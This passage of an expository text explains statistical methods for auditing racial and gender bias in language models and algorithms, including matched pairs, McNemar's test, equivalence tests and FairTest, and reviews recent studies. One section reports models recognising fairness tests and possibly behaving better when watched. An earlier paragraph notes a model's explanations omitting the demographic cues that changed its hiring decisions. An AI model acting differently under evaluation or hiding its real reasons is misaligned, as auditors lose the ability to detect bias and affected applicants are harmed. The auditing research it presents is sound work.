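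An employer would notice two identical résumés under different names, so the researchers in these experiments also varied other details at random. This made the groups alike on average, but not the individual pairs. An auditor can send a language model texts that are identical except for the attribute being tested, in separate conversations, as often as the audit requires. This is also cheap. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) audited 17 models and spent less than $16 on commercial queries, though they ran some of the models on their own computer.

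### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with a base profile, such as a résumé or a patient's case. The profile should contain what the model needs for the decision but leave the decision open. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating and asked four models to assess the pain. Two of the models copied the patient's number every time, so their ratings could not have differed between groups. The researchers removed the number before the main audit.

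Next, the auditor adds a cue to the protected attribute, such as a name, a pronoun or an explicit label, and changes nothing else. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and used an automatic check to reject any difference outside the inserted cues. Such a check matters most when a language model writes the profiles, because the model may change the qualifications along with the cue. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by generating a neutral résumé first, then inserting the cue in a separate step with instructions to preserve the qualifications. An auditor should still compare the texts, because the model may not follow the instructions.

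The auditor then submits both versions and records the decisions. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. Young and Matthews measured this by repeating identical prompts with a different *seed*, the number that determines the random choices. When the prompt stated race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about recommending a strong opioid in 17.9% of repeated pairs. Changing both the seed and the patient's identity altered 19.3% of decisions, only slightly more. Changing the identity but keeping the same seed altered 5.7%. Using the same seed for both versions can therefore remove much of the noise, although Young and Matthews found no benefit for about half of the configurations that accepted a seed.

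### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor submits 2,500 matched pairs of résumés to a hiring model. In each pair, version A has a White-sounding name and version B has a Black-sounding one.

| | B selected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A selected** | 1,105 | 180 |
| **A rejected** | 110 | 1,105 |

The model makes the same decision about both versions in 2,210 pairs, which are *concordant*. The other 290 are *discordant*. If the name has no systematic effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. With *b* pairs favouring A and *c* favouring B, McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

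χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (180 − 110)² / 290 ≈ 16.9

If the null hypothesis is true and the pairs are independent, a value above 3.84 occurs in 5% of audits, and a value of at least 16.9 occurs in about one in 25,000. Some researchers subtract 1 from the absolute difference before squaring it, because counts are whole numbers. This small correction lowers the value from 16.9 to 16.4.

The effect on selection rates is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs:

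(*b* − *c*) / *n* = 70 / 2,500 = 2.8 percentage points

Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.1 points.

Concordant pairs provide no evidence about the direction of the effect because both names led to the same decision. Adding ten thousand more would leave χ² at 16.9 but shrink the effect size from 2.8 points to about 0.6.

Ignoring the pairing would discard most of the evidence. The selection rates are 51.4% for A and 48.6% for B, and the pooled *z*-test from the previous section gives *z* = 1.98 (p = 0.048), which is barely significant. That test treats the 5,000 résumés as if they came from different people, so differences in their qualifications count as noise. McNemar's test compares each résumé only with its own copy and gives an equivalent *z* of 4.1.

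The test detects only a net preference. If 145 pairs favoured the White name and 145 favoured the Black name, χ² would be zero even though changing the name had altered 290 decisions. The model might favour White names for some jobs and Black names for others, or it might be erratic. An auditor should report both counts, not only their difference.

### Names and profiles that recur

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but auditors often reuse names and profiles. Suppose the 2,500 pairs use 50 combinations of names, each in 50 pairs. If the model treats one name unusually, the results of all 50 pairs containing it shift together, so the audit has less evidence than 2,500 independent pairs would provide. The increase in variance is commonly approximated as a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pairs per name combination and ρ is the correlation between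 results that share one. With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9. Dividing the test statistic of 16.9 by 5.9 gives about 2.9, which is no longer significant.

Young and Matthews used two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, for the White man with whom they compared all other patients. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than the White man's, but the average difference was 0.13 points on the 0–10 scale when he was named Greg Baker and only 0.01 when he was named Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, the effect of that one name would have looked like a small bias against White men.

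An auditor can account for repetition by using the repeated unit as the unit of analysis rather than the query. For example, Keita and colleagues average the differences for each résumé and then test those averages. The auditor can also use a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole groups of related pairs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the gap each time. The spread of those gaps gives the confidence interval. If both names and profiles recur, the auditor needs to account for both kinds of repetition.

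### Fourteen language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to fourteen language models. They took 6,006 real US job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different first and last names, drawn from the lists used in the field experiments. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero. The results for seven of the models were as follows:

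| Model and release date | Only the White name selected | Only the Black name selected | White minus Black, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (August 2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B (March 2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
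| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by about as much as the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. (Gao and colleagues use a lower estimate of 1.6 points for those employers, but the headline figure is 2.1.) Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, seven of them even after a Bonferroni correction, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

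These gaps are too small for the four-fifths rule to catch. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98. The table also shows that the net gap can miss decisions that change with the name. GPT-oss-120b decided differently for the two names in 2,803 pairs, more than five times as many as Gemma-4-31B, but only Gemma-4-31B had a significant preference.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from the later stages of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, but they did not test this. The evidence for a change between generations is also limited, because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from before 2024. The researchers clustered their standard errors by job posting but not by name, although each first name must have recurred hundreds of times. The confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow, especially for the smaller gaps.

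### Realistic prompts and other decisions

Independent work supports the direction of the later results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) also found that language models favoured Black and female applicants, with much larger gaps in some settings. They used real information technology résumés and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were at most about 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture taken from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

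Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the gap persisted after they removed those statements. If nobody can predict which details matter, an audit with a simplified prompt is weak evidence of how the deployed system behaves, and the auditor needs the prompt that the employer uses. Even Karvonen and Marks's prompts were not fully realistic, because they typically lacked a detailed job description.

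The models' written reasoning did not help reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an auditor reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

The apparent direction of bias can also depend on which decision the auditor measures. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries instead of selecting candidates. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, gave them $899 more, although Gao and colleagues had found that it favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points.

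Much of this contradiction comes from the cues. Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés differed in names, titles and pronouns, but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. An auditor therefore could not tell whether gender or the description of the applicant's character had changed a model's estimate. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues ran a second experiment on 300 résumés, combining each set of names and pronouns with each set of descriptions. With the descriptions held fixed, a male name and pronouns lowered GPT-4o-mini's estimate by $329, a difference that was not statistically significant. The male descriptions raised it by about 1%. For the other three models in this experiment, the male name and pronouns alone raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5%.

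Young and Matthews found little bias in pain treatment. They tested 24 configurations of their 17 models, varying race and sex through either labels or names. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Six remained significant after correction within a single configuration, all showing a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients than for White men. The choice of model mattered far more. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise than those for pain ratings, so moderate differences remain possible.

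### What a name carries besides race

A name can also suggest social class, age or nationality. If a model ranks Emily above Lakisha, the reason may be the education or income it associates with the names. With Arab, Hispanic or Asian names, the reason may be that it associates them with being foreign or lacking a work permit. Matching the résumés cannot separate these explanations, because the same name can suggest several of these traits at once.

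Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for a class effect by comparing each name's callback rate with the average education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex. These results are reasonable evidence that human employers were reacting mainly to race. Language models may have learned different associations, but an auditor can repeat both checks on a model.

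A model may also fail to detect the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) asked models to infer a user's race from the same prompts it used to test for bias. Llama-3.1 8B identified the user as Black 99% of the time when the prompt stated it, but only 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the list of names, when the prompt contained only a distinctively Black name. A finding of no difference between names might therefore mean that the model treats the groups equally or that it ignored the names.

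### Dialect and other indirect cues

People also reveal their background through how they write, which swapping a name doesn't change. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models suggested less prestigious jobs when text was in African American English. Tonneau and colleagues have since compared dialect with names, explicit labels and earlier conversations as signals of race, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In the dialect version, for example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

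They first measured how much each cue changed a model's answer to each prompt, then checked whether different cues for Black users changed the same answers. Different lists of names had almost identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but averaged only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

Different cues often led to different conclusions about who was at a disadvantage. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three tasks. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue indicated higher outcomes for Black users and another indicated lower ones, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about 32% of the time. The majority may be wrong, but an auditor who tests only names cannot detect the disagreement.

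It is debatable whether an effect of dialect counts as racial bias. Translating a prompt into African American English also made it simpler by a standard measure of reading difficulty, and this measure predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2-7B never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it was apparently reacting to the wording itself. Someone who wants to know whether the model uses race could therefore dismiss the result, but people who write this way still receive different answers, and if most of them are Black, dialect is acting as a proxy for race. Testing equally informal text in standard English would help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

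Realistic dialect is also hard to produce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) changes as few features as possible, such as adding "I'ma" for African American English or "lah" for Singlish, the English spoken informally in Singapore. This keeps the prompt's content stable, but the paper warns that the result may not capture how native speakers write. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate whole prompts and a native speaker review the translations, which produces more natural text but changes more features at once.

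Other details can reveal identity even after an employer removes the names from résumés. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Because this gap could also reflect the universities' prestige or location, the researchers used a separate set of examples to find the models' internal representation of race, then neutralised it. This removed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race. However, the check requires access to the model's internals.

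### Proxies that invented applicants lack

A matched pair isolates the attribute by holding everything else fixed, so it misses disparities that arise through proxies, such as the one in Staples' online prices. The field experiments have the same limitation. Kline and colleagues assigned work histories and other details independently of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that employers preferred applicants from wealthier, more educated or Whiter neighbourhoods. In a real labour market, that preference would further disadvantage Black applicants if they were less likely to live in such places. But in the experiment each group had the same mix of addresses, so the preference did not contribute to the gap between the names.

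Starting from real résumés does not solve this if the auditor changes only the name, since the address, schools and employers remain those of the original applicant. Changing those too would make the two versions more typical of their groups, but the versions might then differ in relevant qualifications. The matched-pair method does not determine which differences a fair model may use, so the auditor would have to decide. If the audit data include real applicants, the auditor can also compare selection rates between groups. If the gap is large but changing names has no effect, this suggests that other inputs cause the gap, and these may be proxies or genuine qualifications.

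## What a finding of no bias establishes

Many audits end without a significant difference between groups, as Young and Matthews's study of pain treatment did once they had corrected for all their comparisons. Such a result can come from a fair model or from a biased model in an audit too small to detect the bias. The p-value cannot distinguish these cases because it is calculated assuming there is no bias. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal treated them as proof of no effect.

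### The detection floor

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model 500 matched pairs of résumés. The model selects only the version with the White-sounding name in 30 pairs and only the version with the Black-sounding name in 24. The gap in selection rates is 1.2 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.41, so the auditor reports no significant bias.

The audit's detection floor, the smallest effect it would detect with 80% power, is about 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 allows for samples in which the estimate falls below the true value. Here the standard error is 1.47 points, so the floor is 4.1 points. If the name shifted selection rates by 2 points, an audit of this size would miss the effect almost three times out of four.

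Correcting for multiple tests increases the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect. With 36 tests, if only one effect is real, its estimate has to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant. The smallest reliably detectable effect is then about 4 standard errors instead of 2.8.

Studies can seem to contradict each other when they differ in the smallest bias they can detect. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) suggests that this may explain conflicting results about models that predict student performance. In higher education, the test sets for these models rarely exceed 2,000 students, and minority groups make up only part of each set.

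### Equivalence tests

A finite sample cannot show that a gap is exactly zero, but it can show that the gap is smaller than some limit. An auditor can do this with an *equivalence test*, a method drug researchers developed to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is then that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, and the auditor needs evidence to reject it.

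The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gap as large as the margin in favour of the first group and one against the same gap in favour of the second. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, the auditor concludes that the gap lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.)

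With a margin of 2 points, four invented audits might come out like this:

| Pairs | Only the White name selected | Only the Black name selected | Gap in points (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 24 | 1.2 (−1.2 to 3.6) | Inconclusive |
| 5,000 | 262 | 248 | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.0) | Within the margin |
| 5,000 | 290 | 240 | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) | Within the margin, but not zero |
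| 5,000 | 400 | 220 | 3.6 (2.8 to 4.4) | Outside the margin |

An ordinary significance test would clear the model audited with 500 pairs and flag the model with the 1-point gap. The equivalence test clears the model with the 1-point gap, because the evidence shows that its bias is small, but is inconclusive for the model audited with 500 pairs. With this margin, the auditor would need about 2,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of clearing a perfectly fair model.

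The auditor has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, the auditor of the 500 pairs could choose a margin of 4 points and declare the model fair. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. That would be a poor rule for bias audits, since the smallest audits would get the widest margins.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) takes its margins from regulation, such as the 5% price difference in a draft Colorado insurance rule. A company passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information". This puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot pass by supplying too little data.

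In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) put the burden of proof for a formal finding of a violation on the accuser. Their auditor declares a violation only if the data show that the gap is larger than permitted. This protects companies from false accusations, but the absence of such a finding does not show that a company's model is fair. Of the four invented audits, only the one with the 3.6-point gap would lead to a declared violation.

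### A test in hiring, lending and medical triage

Equivalence tests matter most when a study reports no bias where earlier work found some. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 language models to assess 600 invented requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, requests with Black-sounding names scored 0.09 points higher than requests with White-sounding names. When the models ranked requests side by side, requests with Asian-sounding names placed 0.067 positions lower than requests with White-sounding names, and Black-sounding names made no detectable difference. Lukk argued that the question format could explain why audits of the same models disagree.

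Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 12 profiles in each domain and presented each profile under 40 different names. The models rated each version from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked sets of four applications, with ties allowed.

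Some of the ranking sets contained one profile under four names, which made the purpose of the test obvious. Others combined four profiles of different quality to disguise it. The researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list, which let them estimate the effect of race across many sets.

The study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men, in three domains and three formats. None of these 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The main test, fixed in advance, was whether the effect of a Black name in hiring differed between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval from −0.15 to 0.17 included a reversal as large as Lukk's.

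The evidence against a ranking penalty in hiring comes from an equivalence test with a margin of 0.067 positions. The first sample was too small for this test, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected another 600 sets. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions, and the far end of its 90% interval was 0.052, inside the margin. They decided to collect more data after seeing the first result, which can bias a test, but the new sets alone give an interval that ends at about 0.055, so the conclusion does not depend on the earlier data.

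They did not run such a test for lending or triage rankings, and it could not have succeeded. Even if the estimated gap had been exactly zero, the intervals would have been too wide:

| Ranking task | Standard error | Detection floor | End of the 90% interval if the estimate were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (combined sample) | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.077 |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.232 | 0.137 |

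A penalty of 0.067 positions therefore remains possible in lending and triage. The floor for hiring is also slightly above the margin, so the hiring result depends on the equivalence test, not the floor. That test compared Black with White names. It is good evidence that these models do not penalise Black applicants by as much as 0.067 positions, but it does not directly rule out the penalty Lukk reported, which was for Asian names.

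In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Such a narrow interval from 2,400 decisions suggests that a given profile almost always got the same decision whatever the name. The name might have mattered more for résumés closer to the borderline.

### Whether a small rating advantage is real

In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's figure. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074). Both intervals exclude zero, but neither result is statistically significant after correction for 36 comparisons.

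Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could take these numbers as evidence of a small, consistent advantage. In hiring, the advantage appeared in four of the five models and was slightly larger when Gemini, the only model that had to reason before answering, was excluded. The correction is also strict. If only one of the 36 tests had a real effect, that effect would need to be about 0.093 points in hiring to pass, so the study could easily have missed an advantage as large as Lukk's 0.090. The equivalence test is more informative because its bound of 0.084 points excludes an advantage of that size, though only just.

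Other studies also suggest that the advantage could be real. Nine of the thirteen newer models tested by Gao and colleagues favoured Black names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) stated the candidates' race explicitly. Across 20 models trained to follow instructions, Black candidates were about 8% more likely to be hired than identical White ones, and 18 of the models favoured them. But when Vohra and Ravikiran let two of their models reason before rating, the advantage in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Most likely, some models slightly favour Black applicants in some settings, and this study was too small to show whether its five models do.

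### Checking the audit with a planted bias

An auditor can check whether a method works by giving it a bias of known size to find. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The method clearly recovered the two larger disparities. Its estimates for the smaller ones were close to the truth, but their intervals included zero, and the dispute with Lukk is about effects of that size. The check also doesn't establish that the models associated the names with the intended races, because the researchers did not measure this.

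They also ran Lukk's original aid requests through their five models. The estimates were in the same directions as Lukk's, with a 0.193-point rating advantage for Black names and a 0.064-position ranking penalty for Asian names, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something about the aid requests, though the evidence for this is weak.

### Effects that come from the audit

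Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The difference was not statistically significant, so list order matters about as much as the applicant's group or more. If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, the order effect would look like racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a simpler solution for comparing two résumés, which is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

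A larger false effect appeared when Vohra and Ravikiran tested reworded instructions. Under one new wording, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names, several times the size of any effect in the main study. The cause was a mistake in assigning names to profiles. Each profile got only some of the names, and the stronger profiles happened to get more White ones. Under the original wording, the profiles shown with Black names had averaged 2.96 and those shown with White names 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to −0.01. They then repeated the test with names spread evenly over the profiles and again found almost no effect.

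The estimate of −0.32 had a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.22, so it would have been statistically significant despite being wrong. An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking that every group has the same mix of profiles, both in the full data and in every subset analysed separately.

### Models that recognise the test

When the four applications in a set differed only in their names, which came from different racial groups, the models judged them tied every time. To check whether the models had recognised the test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each one its earlier request in a new conversation and asked what the request was for. The models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options, and when they answered in their own words, they described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

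Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in racially associated names, the typical model split the money equally every time. In disguised sets it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Models may behave better when they notice a test. Lukk points out that they rarely split the money equally when the requests differed only in the reason for needing help, but this is a weak comparison because a different reason can justify a different amount.

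Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison, with applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models rated these as tied every time too, and called them fairness tests just as often. They may have been hiding a preference, or they may have treated the applications as equal because the differences were irrelevant. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because every set of near-identical applications also looked like a test.

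The ties therefore provide almost no evidence about how a model would rank real applicants, who always differ in other ways. All the ranking results above come from the disguised sets. The models called only 2% of those sets fairness tests when describing them in their own words. They chose that description from a list for 70% of the sets, but also for 74% of similar sets with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably suggested the answer. They never volunteered that description for single applications, so test recognition is less of a concern for the ratings and yes-or-no decisions.

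Allowing ties may have hidden small preferences. Vohra and Ravikiran did not force a strict order because they expected the order of identical applications to depend only on their place in the list. But a slight preference for a name could also break the tie, and rotating the names would cancel out the effect of position. An employer with one interview slot has to choose between tied applicants. The researchers accept that forced ordering could explain part of the reversal Lukk found.

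### When the same input gets different answers

The randomness in language models' answers also affects commercial hiring tools. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported a trial of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal. Staff created ten identical advertisements for a legal job and applied to each with the same CV. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. At the cut-off of 6 that the organisation used in a later test, the CV would have passed for some advertisements and failed for others. Manatal gave one CV written by ChatGPT both 55% and 78% for the same job. Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability was to be expected and that it had since updated its models and scoring.

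An auditor who submitted that CV once under a White name and once under a Black name could easily have mistaken this noise for bias. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise in language models making medical decisions about 16 invented patients. Repeating an identical case changed the main model's decision in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to developer or model size.

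It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if changing a patient's race alters its decisions no more often than repeating the same case does. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. If a model makes a decision with probability *p* for one group and *q* for the other, the chance that two answers differ is:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

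A model can give different answers to identical cases, and a real bias raises the average rate of different answers by only the square of its size. Suppose a model orders a scan for 30% of Black patients and 40% of White patients with the same symptoms. Identical cases would produce different answers 45% of the time on average, and changing the race would raise this only to 46%. McNemar's test is much more sensitive than a comparison of these rates because it uses the direction of each difference. The model would order a scan for only the White patient in 28% of pairs and for only the Black patient in 18%.

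Setting the temperature to zero removes some of this noise. It eliminated disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on an outside company's servers still changed 2.3% of its decisions. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main model's noise. However, the system the auditor tests this way may not be the one the employer or hospital uses, which may answer only once.

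Models also change over longer periods. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about a fifth smaller. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year, while the model providers Facchini examined promised at most six months' notice before changing or retiring a model.

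## Searching many subgroups without false alarms

The tests described so far compare groups that the auditor has named, and checking race and sex separately can miss people whom a model treats badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a model that approves only Black men and White women. With 250 applicants in each combination, the approvals would be:

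| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| **White** | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| **Total** | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The impact ratios for race and for sex are both 1, yet the model refuses every Black woman and every White man. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can also happen by accident, and they found similar disparities in models trained on real data with standard methods. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common techniques for making models fairer often equalise results for single attributes but leave substantial gaps between combinations.

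### The cost of testing every combination

Suppose an auditor's records contain ten yes-or-no attributes. For each attribute, a subgroup's definition can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the attribute, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 definitions. One of these ignores every attribute and so describes the whole population, leaving 59,048 subgroups. If the model treated all of them equally and the auditor tested each at the 0.05 level, about 2,950 tests would falsely indicate bias.

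The number of subgroups grows faster when attributes have more values. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) allows a subgroup to include any set of values for each attribute, such as two age bands out of five. Four attributes with five values each then define about 920,000 subgroups, and a fifth such attribute raises the number to about 29 million.

A Bonferroni correction for 59,048 tests would limit the false alarms, but an estimate would have to be 4.9 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant. To detect a given gap with 80% power, the auditor would need more than four times as many people in the subgroup as for a single test.

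The auditor also has to limit what counts as a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it was wrong about. Search methods therefore usually consider only groups with a simple description, such as researchers under 50.

### How FairTest searches

FairTest, software developed by Tramèr and colleagues, reduces the number of tests by using one part of the data to propose subgroups and another to test them.

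1. The auditor sorts the recorded features into three kinds. *Protected attributes*, such as race, are those for which the auditor wants to find bias. *Contextual attributes*, such as state or occupation, define the subgroups. *Explanatory attributes* are acceptable reasons for different outcomes, such as the department in the Berkeley admissions data. FairTest measures bias only among people with the same value of an explanatory attribute.
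2. The auditor or the software chooses a measure of association between the protected attribute and the model's output. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this can be the difference in selection rates. For several categories it is *mutual information*, which is zero if knowing a person's group gives no information about the output. For numbers, such as age and prediction error, it is the correlation.
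3. FairTest builds a tree from the training data. It tries dividing the population by each contextual attribute, and considers a division only if the association in at least one of the resulting parts is stronger than in the whole. It chooses the division with the highest average association, then repeats the process within each part. By default it stops after five levels or when a part has fewer than 100 members.
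4. FairTest tests the proposed subgroups on the held-out data. It applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests for the smallest p-value, by one fewer for the next smallest, and so on.
5. The report ranks the significant subgroups by the lower end of the confidence interval for the association. It leaves out any subgroup whose association is no stronger than that in a larger group containing it.

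The held-out data are essential because the tree selects subgroups that look biased in the training data, and some of them look biased only by chance. Splitting the data also limits the correction to the subgroups the tree selected.

Tramèr and colleagues simulated a pricing scheme like the one at Staples for about a million invented customers based on census data. The tree produced 224 subgroups, of which 100 were significant on the held-out data and 21 appeared in the report. Nationally, about 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers got the high price. Among White Californians, 8% of lower-income customers and 4% of higher-income customers got it.

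After reading a report, an auditor may want to run another test, for example with a new explanatory attribute. That test needs data that the report did not use. FairTest therefore requires the auditor to declare the number of rounds of testing in advance, and divides the held-out data among them. In the pricing simulation, planning for one, two or three rounds gave reports with 21, 15 and 13 subgroups, respectively.

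### Errors in healthcare and image tagging

Tramèr and colleagues used FairTest on a model that predicted how many times each of 86,359 patients would visit hospital in the following year. The model's average error was 0.42 visits, but its errors increased with age. This association was strongest among patients who had previously received urgent care, for whom the average error was 1.07 visits at ages 61 to 99 and 0.33 at younger ages. An insurer that set premiums with this model could therefore treat older patients unfairly without intending to.

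The researchers suspected that older patients' visits were harder to predict. They measured the model's confidence in each prediction and added it as an explanatory attribute. The association between age and error was close to zero among high-confidence predictions, but it remained among low-confidence ones. They suggested that an insurer could adjust premiums automatically only when confidence was high, which would apply to about half the patients. This would not make the original predictions more accurate for older patients.

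The researchers did not know in advance which of an image tagger's labels might be a problem. They had the tagger assign five labels each to 1,405 photographs of Black people and 1,243 of White people. FairTest used half of the photographs to fit a regression that predicted race from the labels, and picked the 35 labels most strongly associated with each race. It then tested those labels on the other half. The tagger applied "cattle" to 2% of the photographs of Black people and almost none of those of White people, and no photograph with that label showed farm animals. It applied "person" to 96% of the photographs of Black people and 99% of those of White people. The researchers still had to choose race as the protected attribute and record it for every photograph.

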